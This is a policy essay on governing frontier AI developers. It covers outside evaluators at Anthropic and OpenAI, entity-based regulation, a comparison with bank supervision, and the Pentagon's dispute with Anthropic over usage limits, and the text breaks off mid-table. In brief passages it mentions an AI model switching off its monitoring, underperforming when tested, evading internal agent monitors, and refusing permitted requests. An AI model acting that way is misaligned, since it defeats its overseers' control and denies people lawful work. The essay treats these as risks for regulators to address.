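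Anthropic's statement to investors fits the same pattern. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. This was a valid reason, because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration. But Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had read the evidence as meaning that the company had already crossed the threshold. The law punishes companies for misleading investors, which is a reason to trust a statement to them more than an essay. But lawyers also encourage companies to list every conceivable risk so that nobody can later sue them for hiding one, and in that respect the statement deserves less trust.

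### What the case means for premise 5

Premise 5 holds that the state cannot judge these dangers without looking, and METR's work is strong evidence for it. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Data on unreleased models made that argument hard to defend, and an official who tested every product on the market but nothing else would have missed the change in pace.

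A company's reassurances pose the same problem as its warnings. When Mythos Preview turned out far more capable than earlier trends suggested, Anthropic said the gains it could identify came from human researchers without significant help from AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic calling its interviews with those researchers its most direct evidence but also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly". The public could not check this account of the spring, and it cannot fully check that AI played a large part by the autumn.

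An outside evaluator with good access can find real faults, which qualifies the case for government scrutiny. In May, for instance, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. But Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that a government cannot rely on such an evaluator, citing social ties between the two organisations' staff and Anthropic's ability to revoke whatever authority METR has.

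In November, Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's report on the company. Anthropic refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026), in a reply under the same title, asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December and said Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition with their peers ahead of public safety.

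Anthropic's reason for secrecy is not purely selfish. If the redacted methods would speed up other developers, leaking them could worsen the problem METR was measuring. That is a reason not to publish the material, but a much weaker reason not to show it to a few cleared officials at a body such as AISI, which is better equipped than a committee of MPs to protect and interpret it. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. It would be fairer to place all frontier developers under a standing duty to show such evidence to a technical agency in confidence than to subpoena the one company that let an evaluator in and allowed it to publish the result.

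## Whether a developer's internal governance is the state's business

An agency that receives a developer's test results learns what a model can do, but not who in the company read the results or whether any of those people could have stopped the launch. If premise 3 is right and the chance of a disaster depends partly on the developer's decisions, how the company makes those decisions matters to everyone the disaster might affect.

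### Decisions that bear on mass-scale harm

A developer decides when to train a model and when to release it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It also decides how to use a model before release, which outsiders rarely see. An unreleased model may spend months writing the company's software and running its experiments. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe dangers may arise in this period, because a misaligned model could operate without authorisation inside the company or corrupt its successor. Apollo adds that examining the finished model could not have caught incidents such as the one involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

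Suppose a safety team finds that a new model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it, and asks for a month to investigate. If the head of product can overrule the team, it will probably get the month only when no launch is due. If the team can appeal to the board, the outcome depends on what the directors hear and who appointed them. An engineer who can raise the matter only with the manager who dismissed it may have no option but to go to the press.

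A company's charter can also fail to show who holds power in practice. Under OpenAI's charter, the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company had the final say. But when the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days.

Most of what goes on inside a developer, including pay, product design and ordinary quarrels between managers, is still none of the state's business. The state has good reason to know who can dismiss the directors and who can overrule the safety team, but much less reason to choose those people.

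### The resignations of autumn 2026

Two departures that autumn raised doubts about whether developers govern themselves well. Jacob Coxon, the first to leave, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10% but judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026).

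Two people out of thousands are weak evidence, and those who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff. Robinson's complaint still deserves some weight because his job put him close to both what OpenAI knew and what it published.

An outside test supports parts of both accounts. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) describes how two researchers spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors. They also found a serious gap, which was that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

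In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. But resignation is a poor safeguard, because the public learns that something may be wrong without learning what, and the company loses someone who might have objected the next time. Giving staff a protected right to take evidence to a regulator would avoid both problems.

### The case for regulating the company

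Before the state can examine developers' internal decisions, it needs a rule for choosing which developers to examine. Many proposals base that rule on the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), proposes basing it on the company instead.

They begin with the weaknesses of the usual threshold, which is based on training computation. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly used fewer than the 10^26 operations set as a threshold in a Californian bill that year. Such models also do better on many tasks when they use more computation to answer, which a training threshold doesn't count.

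Training computation is also becoming harder to count. Developers once used about 1% of it after the initial stage of training, but by 2025 industry observers put the share at 10–20%. A regulator would have to decide whether to count the computation used to produce artificial training data, or failed runs that are restarted. It would also have to decide whether to count an efficient model that falls below the threshold but was designed by a model above it. Companies could exploit each of these decisions, and American states might decide differently.

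A law that instead applied when a model showed a dangerous ability would reward developers for not testing. A developer that never tested whether its model could deceive people would never trigger the law.

Even a perfect measure of the model would miss dangers that lie elsewhere in the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the examples of a foreign government that steals a powerful algorithm, an insider who sabotages safety systems, and a developer that secretly abolishes an internal check. They also imagine a company with two models, a highly capable agent without dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Together, the two could pose a serious risk that neither poses alone.

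As an example, they suggest a trigger of more than $1 billion in spending on research and development of general-purpose AI, either in the previous calendar year or planned for the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are building frontier systems.

They leave open what a company above the threshold should have to do, but describe a range of duties. The mildest law would require it to report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using, so nobody would have to settle whether an update counts as a new model. The company would also report major decisions likely to add substantial risk. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences and continuous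 inspection.

The argument against relying on training computation alone is convincing. A spending threshold will also become outdated, since $1 billion is already small compared with the leading developers' revenue. But legislators can raise a dollar figure far more easily than they can redefine training.

### Small firms, restructured firms and conglomerates

Rules that cover everything a company does could overwhelm a start-up. A high spending threshold avoids this by exempting companies below it, but a fixed computing threshold covers more small firms each year as computing gets cheaper.

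A firm behind the frontier may still build something dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that entity-based regulation may be inadequate in that case. They think it would still be necessary for the leaders, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. Strict controls on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty, so they would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient. The problem has become more pressing since they wrote, because Moonshot has published a model with roughly the hacking skill of Mythos 5, and an American law about companies cannot put an inspector in Moonshot's offices in China.

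A developer might also divide its research among several subsidiaries so that none spent $1 billion. The law already has ways to deal with this. Banking regulators look for common control, labour law has tests for whether nominally separate firms form one enterprise, and courts can sometimes disregard a corporate shell. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such methods to work especially well here, because so few companies could credibly claim to be at the frontier that a sham division would be obvious.

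Conglomerates pose a different problem. Google's parent, Alphabet, also sells advertising and runs driverless taxis, and an AI regulator has no reason to supervise either. The proposed definition helps by counting only work on general-purpose models, and a law could limit the duties in the same way. But if the parent's board sets the AI division's budget and can overrule its safety team, the regulator needs to question the parent as well.

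### What bank examiners do

Ball and Ramakrishnan take finance as their main precedent. Regulators supervise the bank itself because a failure in its internal processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve medicines product by product because a medicine does not normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

American regulators have long kept resident examiners at the largest banks, who work in the banks' offices, read board papers and internal audits, question managers and tell the banks what to correct. The standard American rating of a bank's health, known as CAMELS, scores management alongside capital, assets, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

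Bank supervisors examine management because a balance sheet shows a bank's position on a single day, and its managers' habits determine what happens next. Silicon Valley Bank met its capital requirements before it collapsed in March 2023. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and the rules let it leave those losses out of its regulatory capital. The Federal Reserve's review blamed the bank's board and managers for failing to control the risk. Access to a company is of limited use, however, if nobody follows up what examiners find. The review also blamed the supervisors, who had 31 warnings outstanding when the bank failed and had not forced it to act on them.

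In September 2026, in a passage that Gyges quotes, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He himself compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

### No capital ratio for AI

Bank examiners can start from an agreed measure of safety, the capital ratio, but AI inspectors would have no such measure. The ratio roughly compares the shareholders' money in a bank with the bank's assets, weighted for risk. A bank with $10 billion of capital can lose that much before its depositors and other creditors lose anything.

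Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes three substitutes, mainly for models that developers use internally:

- Effective compute-at-risk multiplies a model's training computation by its autonomy and its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If a company connected a model to more of its own systems and raised its reach from 0.1 to 0.5, the score would rise fivefold, although the model itself had not changed.
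- Cumulative red-team hours add up the time that experts spend trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours from fully independent testers count as 1,000 if they can examine the model's internals, but as only 200 if they can use it only as the public does.
- An alignment robustness score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure and in unfamiliar conditions.

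A worrying score would lead to more audits, slower deployment or tighter isolation. Inspectors could use such figures to compare companies, but the figures are harder to interpret than a bank's capital ratio. Hours of testing do not absorb losses as capital does, and Mehta grants that a highly tested model is not always safer. Regulators can check banking rules against a long history of bank failures, but AI has no comparable record. Frontier models can also underperform when they detect that they are being tested, a problem regulators do not face when they examine loans.

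Governments also insure bank deposits and lend to banks in a crisis, so bank supervision protects public money. No government has promised to cover an AI developer's losses. This difference matters less than it seems, because the public would bear most of the cost of any disaster large enough to bankrupt a developer.

Without an agreed measure, inspectors would have to rely heavily on their own judgement, and a company could reasonably object if that judgement alone kept its product off the market. It would have much less reason to object if inspectors could only look and report.

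### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Private evaluators now do some of an examiner's work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR calls the exercise entity-based and designed it to be repeated periodically, regardless of when the companies release models. The developers decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

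Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR was starting to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff have Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

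OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and described four evaluators, each with a narrower task. Two of them are METR and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the other two arrangements.

| Evaluator and host | Scope | Publication | Main limits |
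|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, with employee-like access for six staff | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic can require some redactions; METR can disclose them and say whether its findings depended on the missing material |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, examining whether models try to subvert their controls | Two public reports | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
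| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR publishes independently | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks reviewing selected alignment tests | Transluce has editorial control of its report | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
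| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Goodfire publishes findings as the work proceeds | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Altman had promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's voluntary agreements but argues that they fall short of this promise and that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

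Some of the limits on Apollo's reporting affect the matters that are hardest to see from outside. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had overruled the safety team in a private meeting, Apollo might find no other proof. It could usefully report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but readers might not learn what it was.

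Transluce's agreement has a similar gap. Its staff will see at least one internal-only model, but the public will learn nothing about that model from their report. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority will read them. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused.

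An evaluator paid by the developer also has a reason to be lenient if it hopes to keep the client. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study of research acceleration, and Transluce takes none for its pilot. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

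### What a public inspector could add

A private evaluator such as METR depends on the company's consent. It lacks the legal powers a public inspector can be given to demand records, come back after an unwelcome report, order a change and seek penalties for lying. METR wrote in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight.

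Gyges also doubts that METR has enough staff or independence. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's work on Anthropic's research acceleration took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, while one of the largest American banks may have dozens of examiners. METR works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and Gyges argues that the social ties between evaluators and developers would probably disqualify METR under the independence rules for accountants. METR's findings may still be right, and its criticism of Anthropic's risk reports suggests that it can be tough on a company it evaluates, but the public should not have to rely on the character of a few evaluators.

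An inspector who visited every developer could also notice dangers they share. Mehta's example is a way around one company's safeguards that also works on similar systems elsewhere. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but confidentiality terms may prevent it from telling one what it learned at the other.

Public inspection also has weaknesses. American bank examiners' reports are confidential, so the public learns less from them than from METR's. A government may struggle to hire people with the necessary skills, and it may be a customer or an opponent of the company it inspects. After its quarrel with the Pentagon, Anthropic could reasonably hesitate to open its internal records to officials who answered to that department.

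A law could combine the two by requiring every large developer to admit qualified evaluators, forbidding it to dismiss them over an unfavourable finding, and directing their unredacted reports to a technical agency with no role in buying AI. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Legislation can provide access and money fairly easily. To give the findings more influence, it could at least require the board to answer them in writing.

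### Private regulators with a state licence

Some people who distrust a central regulator want the state to license private ones. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that government authorise and oversee several private bodies. A developer could choose to join one, and that body would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm customers cause by misusing its models. Ball thinks a government agency would adapt too slowly to AI, and wants the private bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and how they check developers.

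An earlier proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, which Mehta summarises, also relies on competing private regulators. Governments would set the outcomes these regulators must achieve and audit the regulators. The state would therefore still need its own experts, though perhaps fewer than if it inspected every developer directly.

Competition among certifiers could improve their methods or lower their standards. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies rated many bad securities as safe. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against falling standards, but they would have to counteract the incentive to be lenient that certifiers have when developers can choose among them.

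The voluntary bargain is also weakest for the worst disasters. For the $50 billion firm in the earlier example, protection from lawsuits over such a disaster would be worth at most $50 million a year, even if customers' misuse caused all the damage. That alone would not persuade the firm to join if the certifier required the $200 million safety measure. Protection from smaller and more frequent lawsuits might persuade some firms to join, but the most careless would have the least reason to apply.

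Making certification compulsory above a spending threshold would remove that choice. The state would also no longer need to offer protection from lawsuits in exchange, so developers would keep whatever incentive the risk of being sued now gives them to take care. The state could assign each developer a certifier, or pay certifiers from a common levy, to stop developers from shopping for a lenient one.

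## Who may limit what a model is used for

An inspector can check whether a developer enforces its usage policy, but when the customer is a government, the first question is whether a private company should set such limits at all. Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over this in the winter of 2025–26.

### The talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic's policy for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These restrictions caused no trouble for a long time. While they were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

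The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January, Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days (Tillipman, 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*).

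Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft wording starting in December. Michael tested the restrictions against hypothetical attacks. In one, a Chinese hypersonic missile left 90 seconds to respond, and a human operator might not be able to make out the target. Michael says in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* that Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, but that he wanted terms that would also cover uses nobody could yet predict. He told Pirate Wires that he could not know every exception for a department of three million people. Anthropic disputes parts of his account.

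Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds. In a public statement that Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* quotes, he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence, but said current models were too unreliable to power them. He objected to mass surveillance mainly on principle. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he argued that AI can combine these records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life.

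On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause, and threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk or compel it to supply Claude if it refused. Amodei, who had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, refused publicly on the 26th. President Trump announced the government-wide ban at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline. Michael nevertheless sent Anthropic new wording on 4 March and wrote that the two sides were "very close", which suggests the remaining disagreement was smaller than the public statements implied.

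### The case for leaving it to elected officials

In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued that Congress passes laws, agencies write regulations and everyone else complies. He called it "not democratic" for a vendor to add its own rules, because it would be making policy that nobody voted for. He said he did want safeguards against misuse, provided they suited military work, and that existing law already restricted surveillance and autonomous weapons.

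Stratechery quotes Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, arguing that even simple-sounding restrictions require interpretation. Under a ban on autonomous weapons with an exception for defence, somebody has to decide what counts as autonomous and what counts as defensive. He asks, for example, whether protecting a base or ship during an offensive operation is defensive. If the vendor decides, its executives gain some control over military operations, even if the restriction seemed modest.

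Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, agrees with Luckey but calls his own argument, which compares AI to privately developed nuclear weapons, "more basic and brutal". He concludes that Anthropic must accept a subservient position, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. Gruber recounts that the journalist Nilay Patel called this a case for fascism, but Gruber reads it as a case against rule by corporations. Each is right about a different part of the argument. Ordinary democratic theory holds that elected leaders should set defence policy, but it does not follow that they may remove the head of a company for declining a contract.

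The democratic argument is strong on how the armed forces should fight a foreign enemy, but weaker on whether the government may watch its own citizens, because officials who can monitor their critics closely can also weaken the elections that give them their authority. Thompson shares some of this worry. He observes that many supposed protections against surveillance existed only because watching people took effort, and AI reduces that effort. He proposes new laws and stronger oversight.

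### The case for the seller's right to decline

In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026), law professor Rozenshtein defends the right of companies to choose their customers and terms. He also accepts that the military must control how it uses its tools, since nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the Pentagon an F-35 and then decide which missions it could fly. He reconciles the two principles by arguing that Anthropic can keep its restrictions and the Pentagon can find another vendor.

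The comparison with an F-35 helps Anthropic more than it first appears to. An aircraft maker doesn't choose missions, but it tells pilots how fast and how high the aircraft can safely fly. Amodei's warning about autonomous weapons was largely about technical limits like these. A commander may still decide to exceed an aircraft's limits in an emergency, so a technical concern alone supports a clear warning better than a ban. The seller's unwillingness to take part in killing people by mistake supports the refusal, as does the risk to civilians who never agreed to rely on the product.

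A company has refused the Pentagon before without being punished. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, in 2018 after a staff revolt. The Pentagon continued without it, and in 2025 Google won a $200 million agreement of the same kind as Anthropic's. Michael compared the two disputes and hoped Anthropic would change its mind as Google had.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. That is hard to reconcile with his remark that he had plenty of other vendors, because a seller with willing competitors can withhold only its own product. The main weakness of private limits is that they barely restrain the state, because it can turn to those competitors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement.

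### The case for rules from Congress

Rozenshtein concludes that only legislation can set limits that survive a change of supplier or president. Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy and on what conditions, what companies must or must not build into them, and what the Pentagon must report about their use. In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Castro (2026) also calls for Congress to intervene.

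Some legislators agreed at the time. Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026) quotes Senator Thom Tillis as saying that Congress needed to weigh in on a tool that could enable mass surveillance. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations, lawmakers' only contribution by 27 February seemed to be a letter in which four senators urged the two sides to keep talking.

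A law would have a practical advantage over any vendor's policy. If Congress banned a kind of surveillance, every contract with an "all lawful uses" clause would exclude it without any company having to insist. A legislature is also the right place to settle questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as how much automated analysis of public information is acceptable, or whether autonomous weapons might reduce casualties.

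Legislation is slow, however, and it could not remove every conflict, since a company might still object to something Congress had expressly allowed. Private limits therefore make most sense as a stopgap until Congress legislates, and as a matter of conscience after that. They are a poor substitute for public rules because they change whenever the company changes or the government switches suppliers.

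### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI said its agreement protected its three "red lines" better than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes some of the contract's wording, which is narrower than the company's summary of it. The contract permits "all lawful purposes" and then adds limits.

| Subject | OpenAI's summary | Contract wording, in brief |
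|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing legal authorities; since 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance, even with data bought commercially |
| Weapons | No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent directing of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
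| Other decisions | No high-stakes automated decisions | No high-stakes decisions that require human approval under the same authorities |

If Pentagon policy allows a weapon to act without human control, the quoted wording does not forbid OpenAI's model from directing it. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon cannot loosen the limits by rewriting its policy. Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement, points out that the public cannot judge how this works without seeing the full agreement.

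The amendment of 2 March followed a public backlash and improved the terms. It covers purchased data, which was Amodei's example. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. But Tillipman sees a gap in the word "intentionally". If an analyst asked a model to map a foreign company's contacts, and the model compiled files on 10,000 Americans along the way, the Pentagon could say that it had not intended to watch them.

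She thinks the most important difference between the two companies' approaches is who interprets the limits. Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce, while OpenAI defined its limits largely by reference to existing law and policy, which the government interprets first and often alone. That is some cause for concern, because the NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years under a secret reading of the Patriot Act. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden exposed the programme, a federal appeals court held that the act had never authorised it. Before that ruling, an "all lawful uses" clause would have given a vendor little ground to object.

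Documents released later leave some doubt about what the parties agreed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says the document was an early draft and that the company rejected the phrase. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that an amendment dated 27 February has a section on "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The public therefore has to rely largely on OpenAI's account.

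### Limits in the contract and limits in the software

Software can still carry out a request that the developer's contract forbids, perhaps without the developer's knowledge. The Intercept reported that when Amodei was asked whether Claude had been involved in an American air strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. A developer that discovers a breach can usually only seek a remedy or end the contract.

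Limits built into the software work at the moment of use. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests, uses separate programs called classifiers to detect and block others, and keeps the models on servers it controls. It says that running the models only in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the device itself. This is an obstacle for a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio link, but a weapon with a working connection could still receive targets from a distant server.

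For a soldier, the main drawback of a built-in limit is that it can fail unpredictably. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. A unit under attack cannot wait for a correction the way a public health agency usually can. If a classifier wrongly blocked one lawful request in 1,000 and the armed forces made 200,000 requests a day, it would wrongly block 200 a day, and the forces would not know in advance which ones. A contractual limit avoids this problem because commanders can read it beforehand and plan around it.

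The Pentagon's choice of supplier looks odd because, on the published description, OpenAI seems to have had more technical ability than Anthropic to interrupt a military operation. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael feared a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it useless to the military. Tillipman thinks the Pentagon preferred OpenAI's terms because they removed the risk of a model being disabled during an operation. Yet Anthropic's two restrictions were only written terms, and the court found it undisputed that the company could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. OpenAI kept the right to run and update classifiers on a live service.

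The Pentagon may have cared more about who had the final say. But OpenAI's agreement may only have postponed that dispute. Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if OpenAI's safeguards blocked something that the "all lawful purposes" wording permits. Hegseth's January memo told officials to use models free of policy constraints that might limit lawful military applications, which suggests the Pentagon would want that wording to prevail. A sensible contract would settle this in advance, for example by listing the built-in refusals, letting military testers measure them and specifying who can switch them off in an emergency.

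### Refusing, buying elsewhere and compelling

People on both sides often treat three questions as one: whether a company may refuse a use, whether the state may then buy from someone else, and whether the state may punish or compel the company. In this dispute, almost nobody seriously contested the state's right to buy from someone else. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers, and the court called the Pentagon "undisputedly free" to choose its vendor.

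The government's freedom to drop an AI supplier matters to people of every political view. Rozenshtein imagines a president in 2029 whose AI supplier, Elon Musk's xAI, refuses to support asylum processing or the enforcement of civil rights. Many people who took Anthropic's side would want that president to be able to drop xAI. That would be consistent with their support for Anthropic, because dropping a supplier is different from trying to ruin it.

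Execution drugs are a good test case for a company's right to refuse. In 2011 Hospira, the only American producer of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, stopped making it after Italy, where it planned to produce the drug, demanded assurances that prisons would not use it in executions. Pfizer and other companies later restricted sales of their drugs to prisons. The democratic argument applies fully here, since elected legislatures had authorised the death penalty and the companies were obstructing it. But few people would say that a state was entitled to destroy Pfizer for refusing, and states generally responded by finding other suppliers, drugs and methods. Alabama, for example, began using nitrogen gas in 2024.

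Thompson could reply that a drug company could never rival an army, but that difference applies to every frontier developer, not just Anthropic. The drug cases also show how easily contractual limits fail when products pass through intermediaries. Some prisons bought drugs from distributors despite the manufacturers' restrictions, and a developer faces a similar problem when its model reaches the military through another contractor.

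SpaceX is a harder case. In September 2022 Ukraine asked it to activate its Starlink satellite internet service near Crimea so that sea drones could attack the Russian fleet. Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. SpaceX had a reasonable claim to decide whether to join an attack, but Ukraine had no comparable service and learned of the limit in the middle of a war. Michael feared something similar from Anthropic. The remedy is to agree on the limits before soldiers depend on the service, and to require the supplier to give notice before changing them. Anthropic's restrictions met the first condition, because the Pentagon had known about them from the start.

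A government can buy elsewhere only if another supplier can meet its needs. Until late February, Claude was reportedly the only frontier model available for classified work. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders depended on it so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use its powers to keep the model until it had a replacement. A state can reasonably insist on a transition period then, especially during a war. But rivals were ready to supply the Pentagon, so the dependence was temporary and did not justify permanent control.

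Compulsion would be easier to defend if the model had no substitute. Suppose attackers were shutting down power stations, and only one company's model could find the flaw they were using. If the company refused to help, people could die for lack of a product that already existed. The state would then have a good case for compelling access for that purpose, for a limited time, with fair payment and court review. It would have a weaker case for making the company's engineers retrain the model to do something they had designed it to refuse, because that would compel their labor as well as access to the product.

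Even if the company were the state's only supplier, the state would have no reason to punish it in a way that threatened its survival, since doing so could leave the state with no supplier. Where substitutes exist, such a punishment adds nothing to the state's supply. It may frighten other vendors into accepting the government's terms, but the government can instead ask Congress to require every vendor to accept them.

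## The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon could stop buying Claude without any special power. Hegseth also wanted to keep Anthropic out of other companies' military work, so he used two statutes that let officials exclude a technology supplier on security grounds. A federal court in California held that he had broken one of them and violated the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that he had complied with the other.

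### The laws of 2010 and 2018

Congress passed the older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a globalised computer industry left military systems open to attack, for example by a supplier that shipped counterfeit parts or hid malicious code in a program. The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the terms of the 2010 law in her August judgment, and the D.C. Circuit did the same for the 2018 law in its September opinion.

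| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2010) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Defense | The head of the agency that wants to exclude the supplier |
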